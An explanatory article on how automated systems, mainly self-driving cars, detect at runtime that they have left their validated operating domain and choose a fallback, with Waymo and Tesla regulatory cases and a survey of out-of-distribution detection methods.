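# Detecting at runtime that a system has left its validated domain, and choosing what it does next

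## What a validated domain is and what should happen at its edge

An automated system's validated domain is the range of conditions in which there is evidence that it performs acceptably. Engineers get this evidence by testing the system under particular conditions, which for a vehicle include certain roads, weather and traffic. Outside that range the system may still work, but the tests no longer give anyone a reason to rely on it. Conditions change while a system runs, so a system in open use will eventually meet some that its makers never tested. Research on this problem covers how a running system can detect that it has left its validated domain and what it can do next. It can restrict itself (by driving more slowly, for example), move to a low-risk state, or hand over to a person. Most of the settled vocabulary comes from road vehicles. More recent work applies the same ideas to language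 model agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools that act on files, services or accounts.

### A car enters fog

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and its makers have validated it for visibility of 150 metres or more. It enters fog in which its cameras can detect a stationary vehicle only from 60 metres away. If the software takes half a second to respond and the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car travels 15 metres before braking and 90 metres while braking, so it needs 105 metres to stop. It would still be doing about 76 km/h when it hit a lorry stopped in its lane.

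To notice the fog in time, the car needs a runtime monitor, a component that watches the running system and raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. The monitor might estimate visibility from the contrast in the camera images and compare the estimate with 150 metres. The car travels 30 metres for every second this takes. The software then has to choose whether to carry on more slowly, leave at the next exit, stop on the hard shoulder, or ask the person in the driving seat to take over. The right choice depends on things a visibility monitor does not measure, such as whether there is a shoulder and how close the next car is behind. If the car slows to 22 metres per second, about 80 km/h, its stopping distance falls to just under 60 metres and it can again stop within the distance its cameras cover, but braking too hard could cause a rear-end collision. If a person is available,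 the car hands over, and that person needs time to look up and work out what is going on. The system also needs a separate condition for resuming, because fog comes in patches, and a system that dropped out at 149 metres of visibility and came back at 151 would keep switching control back and forth.

The five steps are to notice, decide, act, hand over and resume. They need not happen in exactly that order (some systems ask the person first and stop only if nobody answers), and not every case uses all five.

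Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* describes a real case from San Francisco in April 2023. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, met dense fog at around six in the morning, pulled over, and moved off as it began to clear. Detecting the fog, stopping and then resuming is roughly what one would want, but five of the cars had stopped in a cluster. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog*, they made a residential street impassable until the fog lifted some minutes later. Waymo told Reuters that it planned software updates for both fog and parking.

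### Fallback, and who is responsible for it

The standard terms come from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call it today's prevalent scheme but report a gap between the clarity it offers and what its various users understand.

J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, place, weather and time of day. Fallback is what the system or a person does once normal operation can no longer continue. The text of the standard in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* calls for fallback after two kinds of event: a failure that stops the system from driving reliably, such as a broken radar, and an exit from the ODD, such as when a fully working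 car meets fog it was not designed to drive in.

A person can perform the fallback by continuing to drive manually. An automated system performs it by reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that brings the vehicle to that state is a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The UN's draft rules for automated driving, which are not yet in force, call the state a "mitigated risk condition" instead. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object (United Nations, 2026).

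J3016 requires a vehicle in a "minimal risk condition" to be stable and stopped, but sets no limit on the risk that remains. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes four years of pressing for a minimum safety requirement, under which a stop in an active lane would not automatically qualify as a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) cite some evidence for this concern in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. They describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The stop was unsafe under the assumptions of that earlier study.

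J3016 also sorts systems into levels by who does what. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises and performs any fallback. At level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making one. Some level 3 systems can stop by themselves when the road has an empty shoulder, but they remain at level 3 because they cannot guarantee this everywhere in their ODD. If the person never responds, J3016 leaves what happens next to a separate function of the vehicle, which might stop it in its lane. China's new mandatory standard is stricter. As the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a level 3 system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre itself when the person fails to take over, and this rule applies to new vehicle types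 from July 2027.

At level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. The maker of a level 4 vehicle may let a person take over, or may prevent this if doing so reduces the risk of a crash.

These levels describe the role a person is expected to play, whether or not they play it. A driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) points out. At levels 1 and 2, that role includes noticing that the car has left its ODD. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (Cho, 2020) found that drivers can fail to notice because they have no means of observing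 the relevant condition, miss the signs, or do not know where the system's limits lie. Too much trust in the automation is one cause of these failures.

Crashes can result when a system does not detect that it has left its validated domain. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. Its software should detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, stepped up its investigation of that software in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those that the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded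 that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has since asked Tesla how long each step takes. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, requests the time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These intervals cover most of the five-step chain. Each delay may look tolerable by itself while the total leaves the driver no time. The letter also requests a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise, and notes that the drivers may not have known that the system had met conditions beyond its abilities.

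Much of fallback happens outside the ODD. A car that has to stop because of fog, for example, must find the shoulder in that fog. J3016 allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs a fallback, but this doesn't ensure that the system can do so. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator cannot control the car properly, and the car's own system is already outside the conditions it was built for, so neither can bring it to a proper stop. They propose drawing the boundary around the conditions in which the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. That seems right well beyond remote driving. The emergency manoeuvre has to work in a wider range of conditions than the normal driving it replaces.

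### Three boundaries that come apart

So far "the edge" has meant the edge of the ODD, which people define in writing. A system that contains machine learning has two other edges, one around the model's training data and one around the conditions in which the system performs well. The three don't necessarily coincide, though people often speak as if they do.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains how the last two differ. A trained model is a function *f* that maps an input *x*, such as an image, to a prediction of the correct answer *y*. Its training examples come from one probability distribution, P_train, and the cases it meets in use come from another, P_test. Distribution shift means that the two differ. In one common form, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers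 stays the same, as when a drone's vision model learns from daytime images and is then used at night. An input from the changed distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary of competence instead separates the inputs on which *f* should be trusted from those on which it should not, and it depends on what the prediction is for. An error of half a metre in the position of a lorry 100 metres ahead hardly matters for keeping a distance, but an error of the same size in a parking bay could cause a collision.

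A system's written ODD can include conditions that its training data lack. If the drone's ODD includes night flights but its training data do not, the drone is inside its ODD and outside its training data whenever it flies at night. A car's training data may also include plenty of snow even though its makers have excluded snow from the ODD.

A system can also perform badly before it reaches its written boundary. Waymo designs its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, yet Fortune (2025) described a group of them crowding an intersection during a San Francisco power cut. On the other hand, a car that requires at least 150 metres of visibility will probably still drive well at 145, just outside its boundary.

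Detection is hardest when what a system was trained on differs from what it can handle. Suppose a car comes up behind a flatbed lorry carrying a carousel, which is unlike anything in its training images, but judges the lorry's distance and speed correctly. A monitor that measures unfamiliarity would score the input as extreme, although the car should respond as it would to any other lorry. Conversely, Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose actuators slowly wear out. The commands and positions that reach its control model may look just like those in the training data, but the drone no longer moves as the model predicts, and the predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. Such failures can occur even when P_test and P_train are identical, because a model can still do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered.

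A monitor that measures unfamiliarity would raise a false alarm on the carousel and miss the worn actuator. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of unacceptable cases that it lets through. A better measure of unfamiliarity would not correct either error, because it would only locate the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases more precisely, when the boundary that matters is between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

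The validated domain is best understood as an estimate, based on tests, of where the system is competent. Somebody must first decide what performance is acceptable. Under the draft UN rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). Cho proposes drawing the ODD itself this way, around the conditions in which the risk from a system failure stays acceptable. If that works, the written boundary follows the tested one. Even then, a single condition inside the boundary, such as "dry motorway, daylight", covers millions of different scenes, and a system that performs excellently across the condition overall can still perform terribly in a handful of them.

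### Why the system's own confidence does not settle it

The boundary that matters is the limit of the model's competence. A running system cannot measure competence directly because it would need the correct answers, and if it had those it would not need the model. An obvious but imperfect substitute is the model's own confidence. Many classifiers report a probability with each answer, so a car could drive itself while the probabilities are high and hand over control when they fall.

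A typical classifier computes a score for each category it knows and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Say the categories are car, lorry and motorcycle, and a grey smear in the fog gets scores of 8, 2 and 1. Softmax gives "car" a probability of 99.7%. Subtracting 10 from each score makes all three negative but leaves that probability unchanged, because only the differences between scores count. The probability measures how much better "car" fits than the other categories, so it can't show that none of them fits unless the designers add a category for "none of these".

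Engineers can calibrate a model by adjusting it until its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. They do this on data they have, and Sinha and colleagues warn that the match is hard to keep under distribution shift. Softmax classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The confidence figure comes from the same training as the prediction, so whatever makes the prediction wrong can easily make the confidence wrong too.

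Object detectors also typically attach confidence scores only to the objects they find, so a lorry that the detector misses gets no score. NHTSA noted that in each of the further crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Confidence does often fall when a model is performing poorly, and a monitor can use it alongside other evidence, but somebody has to test how well it tracks real errors in the conditions where it is supposed to give warning.

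The designer of any such system still has to work out how reliably it can detect that it has left its validated domain, and whether there is a safe thing for it to do next. The two answers depend on each other. A delivery robot that can pause on a wide pavement with almost no disruption can use a sensitive monitor, even one that raises many false alarms. A car in the middle lane of a foggy motorway needs a monitor that raises far fewer, because a needless stop there may itself cause a crash. For a language model agent halfway through changing a company's records, it is not obvious what a safe fallback would be.

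## Writing the domain down so that it can be checked while the system runs

Software cannot check whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD) if the ODD is described only as "the car drives itself on motorways in good weather". To check its own ODD, a vehicle needs a list of attributes, the values each may take, and a way to measure each one while driving.

### Attributes and permitted values

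Most written ODDs now draw on a common set of attributes. The British specification BSI PAS 1883 organises these attributes into a taxonomy, a tree to choose from when writing an ODD. It covers scenery (divided roads, T-junctions), environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements, including other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. ISO 34503, an international standard, uses the same taxonomy and adds a high-level format for the definition. *OpenODD*, from ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, is a language that both people and computers can read. It requires every attribute to be measurable and verifiable, so that an engineer can check a simulation or a recorded drive against the ODD automatically.

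ASAM also separates the ODD from what it calls the operational domain, meaning the conditions actually present on the road.

No list of attributes can cover everything a road may contain, as PAS 1883 notes, so an ODD needs a rule for whatever it does not mention. A permissive ODD includes anything unmentioned, while a restrictive one excludes it. If livestock is not mentioned, a flock of sheep on the carriageway is therefore outside the ODD only under the restrictive rule. Either rule gives a yes or no for every case on paper, and ASAM wants this sharp boundary so that a vehicle can tell when to begin its fallback. But a car that can't recognise sheep can't tell that they have put it outside a restrictive ODD.

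### From an attribute to an alarm

The table below sets out six attributes for an imaginary motorway system. The system is the car from the fog example, which drives at up to 30 metres per second and needs 150 metres of visibility. The numbers are illustrative.

| Attribute | Permitted values | What the car has to go on | Kind of measurement | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Listed motorway sections | Satellite position matched to a stored map | Direct | 2 km before the section ends |
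| Own speed | Up to 30 m/s | Wheel rotation | Direct | 29 m/s |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Contrast in the camera images | Proxy | 200 m |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Light scattered by drops on the windscreen | Proxy | 7 mm per hour |
| Lane status | Open to traffic | Cones, signs and arrow boards in the camera images | Proxy | First sign of a closure |
| Grip of the road ahead | Friction coefficient of at least 0.55 | Nothing until the tyres are on it | None | None; a temperature limit stands in |

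Even the direct measurements depend on other information being correct. The car may measure its position to within a metre and still have the wrong information about the road because its map is a month old.

Proxies can produce both false alarms and misses. A windscreen sensor registers spray from a lorry as a cloudburst after the rain has stopped. Low sun or a dirty lens reduces contrast on a clear day, as fog would, while a real fog bank 200 metres ahead may hardly change the contrast of the road nearby. Lane status is the hardest to judge by proxy, because a highways office decides whether a lane is open and the car can only infer that decision from the objects that workers have put out.

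Grip matters because the fog example assumed braking at 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.51 (5 divided by 9.81, the acceleration due to gravity). Gentle cruising uses little of the available grip, so the car has little evidence of the limit until it brakes hard. The designers can compensate with a stricter limit on something the car does measure, such as ruling out all driving below 3°C. That keeps the car off most icy roads, but also off many cold, dry roads where it could have driven safely.

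The alarm must go off before the limit is reached, to allow for measurement error and response time. If a quantity must stay above a limit *L*, the alarm should be set at *L* + *e* + *rt*, where *e* is the largest likely measurement error, *r* is the fastest rate at which the quantity falls, and *t* is the time the car needs to detect the fall and finish responding. For example, suppose visibility must stay above 150 metres. If the visibility estimate can be 20 metres too high, visibility falls by up to 2 metres per second, and the car needs 15 seconds (five to average its images and ten for a person to take over), the alarm should be set at 150 + 20 + 30 = 200 metres.

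With this margin, the car does not drive itself when visibility is between 150 and 200 metres, although it has been shown to perform acceptably in that range. A better sensor would reduce *e* and a faster handover would reduce *t*, but *r* is a guess about how quickly visibility will fall. When a car drives into a dense fog bank, visibility might fall from 300 metres to 60 in two seconds. If *r* were set to that rate, the formula would put the alarm at nearly two kilometres, and the car would hardly ever drive itself.

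### How much warning an exit gives

A car can use a map to predict some exits from its domain. At 30 metres per second, an alarm two kilometres before the end of the approved section gives it 67 seconds, enough to ask the driver to take over, wait, and ask again. Dusk is nearly as predictable. One use ASAM foresees for a shared format is that a road operator could warn a vehicle that its chosen route is likely to take it outside its ODD.

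Rain usually builds up over minutes, so the margin works as intended for rain. The car can also slow down as conditions worsen, which gives it more time.

An accident scene gives almost no warning. If it comes into view at 150 metres and the car needs 105 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, the car has 45 metres, or a second and a half, to recognise the scene before it must brake. A threshold on a weather reading doesn't help with this. The designers can only improve recognition or have the car drive more slowly wherever its view is short.

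Police can also create an exit from the domain that has no fixed location. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one example, the traffic break, from Hogan's experience of Californian freeways. A patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back while others clear the road ahead. There may be no cones or signs, and the restriction moves with the patrol car. Human drivers who have never encountered a traffic break generally work out that they should stay behind the car.

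A condition can also outlast the evidence for it. One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls followed a collision at a junction under manual traffic control. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A monitor that evaluates each moment separately would then classify the junction as back to normal. The written definition of such a condition has to cover how it ends as well as how it begins.

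### Drawing the boundary from data

A table that gives each attribute its own limits counts every combination of values within those limits as inside the domain. But a car that performs well at 30 metres per second on a dry road and at 20 in heavy rain may not perform well at 30 in heavy rain. Engineers can write rules that link attributes only if they know the links beforehand, and for something like weather they often don't.

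Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions. The simplest method, drawing a convex boundary around all the recordings, can include conditions nobody has tried. For example, if the recordings include heavy rain (10 mm per hour) at 10°C and a dry road at −10°C, the boundary also encloses the midpoint, 5 mm per hour of rain at 0°C, which is close to freezing rain.

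Their method instead treats each recorded condition *x*ᵢ as an anchor and gives any new condition *x* an affinity to it between 0 and 1. The affinity is exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from the anchor in units of a width that the method sets separately for each anchor and each attribute. It then combines the affinities:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

A condition *x* is inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold ζ. With only the two anchors above and widths of 5°C and 3 mm per hour, α is about 0.07 for the freezing rain and 0.87 for rain of 9 mm per hour at 8°C. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the freezing rain and include the rain at 8°C.

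The makers may also have samples that they know are outside the domain. If any of these scores above a ceiling set below ζ, the method finds the highest-scoring one, shrinks the anchor that contributes most to its score, and repeats until they all score below the ceiling. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. They set ζ by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from held-out examples so that the error rate is bounded if new cases resemble them. They tested the approach on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case.

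The resulting boundary follows the data and comes out the same each time, which appeals to anyone who has to certify it. But the calibration limits only the share of legitimate conditions that the boundary wrongly excludes, so it controls false alarms. For misses, the guarantee covers only the outside samples already collected.

The choice of attributes is a further limit. A motorway lane full of cones can have the same temperature, rainfall and visibility as an open one. If lane closures are not recorded as a dimension, the two have identical coordinates, and no amount of data will separate them. If they are recorded, the car must still supply a value for that dimension while driving, which here means recognising the cones. Christensen and colleagues leave neural detectors out of their method because, they argue, a learned detector would need its own assurance case and ODD, but it is hard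 to see how a car could identify lane closures without a learned detector.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver to notice a mistake, spent much of 2026 on this problem. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and later allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

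*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, gives the company's account of that spring's incidents. On 11 April one car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The closures were planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have marked them as boundaries on the map. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put mitigations in place. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

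Waymo said its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would not help a car that identified the cones but still ranked another danger above them. The filing does not break down the entries by cause.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and reduce speed when the car detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain proxy because it does little harm if the car is wrong. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and allow more remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle without steering it. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates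 the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the later recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280, briefly using the shoulder. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software the same day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

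On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on freeways. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already finished the update for manual traffic control. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

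A ban on entering closed lanes is a very clear boundary, but it gave no protection when the car did not recognise the closure, because its software still treated the road as open. Closures also take many forms. The April entries involved signs at ramps, the May entries involved cones beside a lane, and a police traffic break may have neither. An engineer can write "lane closed" as one attribute with two values, but the car has to recognise every form of closure.

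A ban on freeway driving is a temporarily restricted domain, a narrower ODD that applies until the makers have fixed a problem. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the June recall and noted that Waymo had "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving". The restriction works because it replaces a condition that the cars recognise unreliably with one that they can check against a map, but it also rules out every open freeway. Hogan points out that even a map boundary can fail, asking what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway where it isn't allowed.

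Waymo used a similar restriction for floods. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes how one of its cars drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo then tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The underlying fault was different, however, because the car could recognise the condition and still respond too weakly. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

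### Waymo's account and the regulator's

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that cars kept entering active construction zones where workers and equipment were present. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May, and this recurrence was the DMV's main concern.

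Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane events, which it described as "largely isolated incidents" in a statement that Potter quotes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It called the recalls standard steps in refining its technology as it expands. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned Sataua that the software and vehicles have changed a good deal over those miles.

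Waymo's figures and the DMV's finding are compatible. A crash rate averaged over all driving is a poor measure of the risk in a rare condition, because that condition contributes so few of the miles. The absence of collisions in the closed lanes is also weak evidence of low risk. If the eleven autumn incidents were independent, the absence of collisions would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident. A collision count also doesn't measure how often cars fail to recognise a closure, which is what the DMV was worried about.

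The safety researcher Phil Koopman had criticised Waymo's approach in June. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* describes the freeway closures as the third problem, after flooded roads and stopped school buses, in which a quick fix led to more incidents and then a recall. Waymo's committee did begin meeting the day after the five Phoenix entries, and it restricted driving. But the November events support Koopman's criticism of the fixes, because cars entered closed lanes after the April mitigations, again after the June software and again after the update of 6 November.

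The DMV has given no date for lifting its restriction. According to Potter, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

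## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A car that checks only the attributes in its written operational design domain (ODD), such as visibility, rain and speed, won't raise an alarm for a sofa lying in the lane. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual each input is compared with the model's training data, so it doesn't need a list of attributes. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

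Most detectors work alongside an already trained classifier. The layers before the last turn an image into a feature vector *h*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarise what the image contains. The last layer turns *h* into a score for each class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can use the logits, the features or both.

Researchers test detectors on a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other common figure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when its threshold is set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Both figures are calculated as if every unfamiliar input should raise an alarm.

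### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector, which dates from 2016, uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it rates most likely. It raises an alarm when that probability is low. This adds almost no computation at runtime because the classifier has already computed the probabilities.

The energy score, from 2020, also uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For logits *z*₁ to *z*_K it is, in its basic form:

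E(*x*) = −log(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_K))

The energy is low when at least one class has a large logit, and an input with high energy is treated as unusual. Computing the energy takes one extra line of arithmetic.

Take a classifier with three classes (car, lorry, motorcycle) and three invented images:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in clear view | 9, 3, 2 | 99.7% | −9.0 |
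| A half-hidden vehicle, either a car or a lorry | 7, 7, 1 | 49.9% | −7.7 |
| A sofa | 2, −3, −4 | 99.1% | −2.0 |

For the clear car, the three exponentials are about 8,103, 20 and 7, which add up to 8,131 after rounding. The maximum softmax probability is 8,103 divided by 8,131, or 99.7%, and the energy is −log(8,131), or −9.0. For the sofa, the exponentials are 7.39, 0.05 and 0.02. They add up to only 7.46, but the probability of "car" is still 99.1%.

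With a threshold of 90%, the maximum softmax probability would wrongly flag the half-hidden vehicle, which belongs to a familiar class, and wrongly pass the sofa. An energy threshold of −5 would correctly pass the vehicle and flag the sofa, but it flags the sofa only because the sofa's logits are small. If an unfamiliar object shares the features by which the classifier recognises lorries, its lorry logit is large and both scores look normal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

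### Distance from the training examples

Other detectors use the features, which hold more information than a handful of logits. The Mahalanobis distance, introduced for this purpose in 2018, measures how far an input's feature vector lies from the nearest class average:

M(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the training examples in class *c*. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where examples of the same class vary little. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the average car is at (0, 0), far from the other classes. An input at (3, 0) scores (3/2)² = 2.25. An input at (0, 2) is closer to the average car in Euclidean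 distance, but it scores (2/0.5)² = 16, which marks it as much more unusual.

With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the system stores about two million numbers, which is little compared with the classifier. The method assumes that every class forms a single cloud of points and all the clouds have the same shape. Real features often break this assumption, partly because feature vectors vary widely in length. A 2025 version called Mahalanobis++ scales every vector to length one before measuring distances.

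A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training examples and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest one. It makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, but it requires memory and search time. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for this research, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. At 1,024 features per image, the vectors take up about 5 gigabytes, and the system must search them for every new image. Rare but legitimate inputs cause false alarms because they have few neighbours. If the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, the detector cannot tell them apart.

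### Ensembles, density models and reconstruction

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, and it can use their disagreement as a warning. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The disagreement is:

H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

If one model gives an object a 100% probability of being a car and another gives it a 100% probability of being a lorry, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is zero, so all of the 0.69 comes from their disagreement. If both models predict 50–50, the disagreement is zero, and the image itself is probably ambiguous.

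Five models need roughly five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding approximation, runs a single network several times with random parts switched off. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) consider both approximations insufficient for most safety-critical use at runtime but suitable for verification before release. More training data also leaves less room for the models to disagree, even about objects absent from that data. Li and colleagues estimated this kind of uncertainty for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that its OOD detection got worse as they added training data, approaching that of a single model.

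A density model tries to learn the distribution of the training data directly. It gives each input a probability density *p*(*x*) and treats inputs with low density as unusual. This usually requires running a second network. However, an input can have low density even if it comes from the training distribution. Suppose half the training data are dogs and half are cats, with 1,000 equally common breeds of dog and 10 equally common breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density model that tracks breeds would treat every dog as far more unusual than every cat.

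Even a perfect model of the density of familiar inputs may not be the best detector, because it contains no information about where unfamiliar inputs lie. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.855, because it rates −2 as just as suspicious as 2. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.921. To get that ranking from a density model, one would have to move its centre far to the left, where it would fit the familiar data very badly.

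Reconstruction models compress an input and then rebuild it. Engineers train them only on familiar data, hoping they will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, and use the reconstruction error to score how unfamiliar an input is. The method needs a second network, or at least an extra branch, and it fails when the model is flexible enough to rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to movement instead of images. A network forecasts the next stretch of a ship's or robot's motion and then reconstructs that forecast, so the reconstruction error is available before the motion happens. The system flags a forecast as OOD when this error exceeds the average for familiar data by a set number of standard deviations, such as three. Monte Carlo dropout separately measures the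 forecast's uncertainty. The AUROC reached 0.98 for a simulated ferry in added wind, waves and currents and 0.96 for an office robot with added sensor noise. The researchers chose these disturbances, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of disturbance. A wrong forecast that looks like ordinary motion could also pass, because the reconstruction error is calculated without the actual motion.

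### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure, also from 2018, changes the classifier itself. During training, engineers add images from outside its classes and train it to be maximally unsure about them. The quantity that training minimises is:

(average error on familiar images) + α × (average error on outlier images)

The target for an outlier is an equal probability for every class, which is one third each in the three-class example. The weight α sets how much the outliers count in training. The method then uses the maximum softmax probability as the score, so it needs no extra computation at runtime.

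It is hard to choose which outliers to train on. Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The method improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%, because the model had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including many that an ordinary classifier would have classified correctly.

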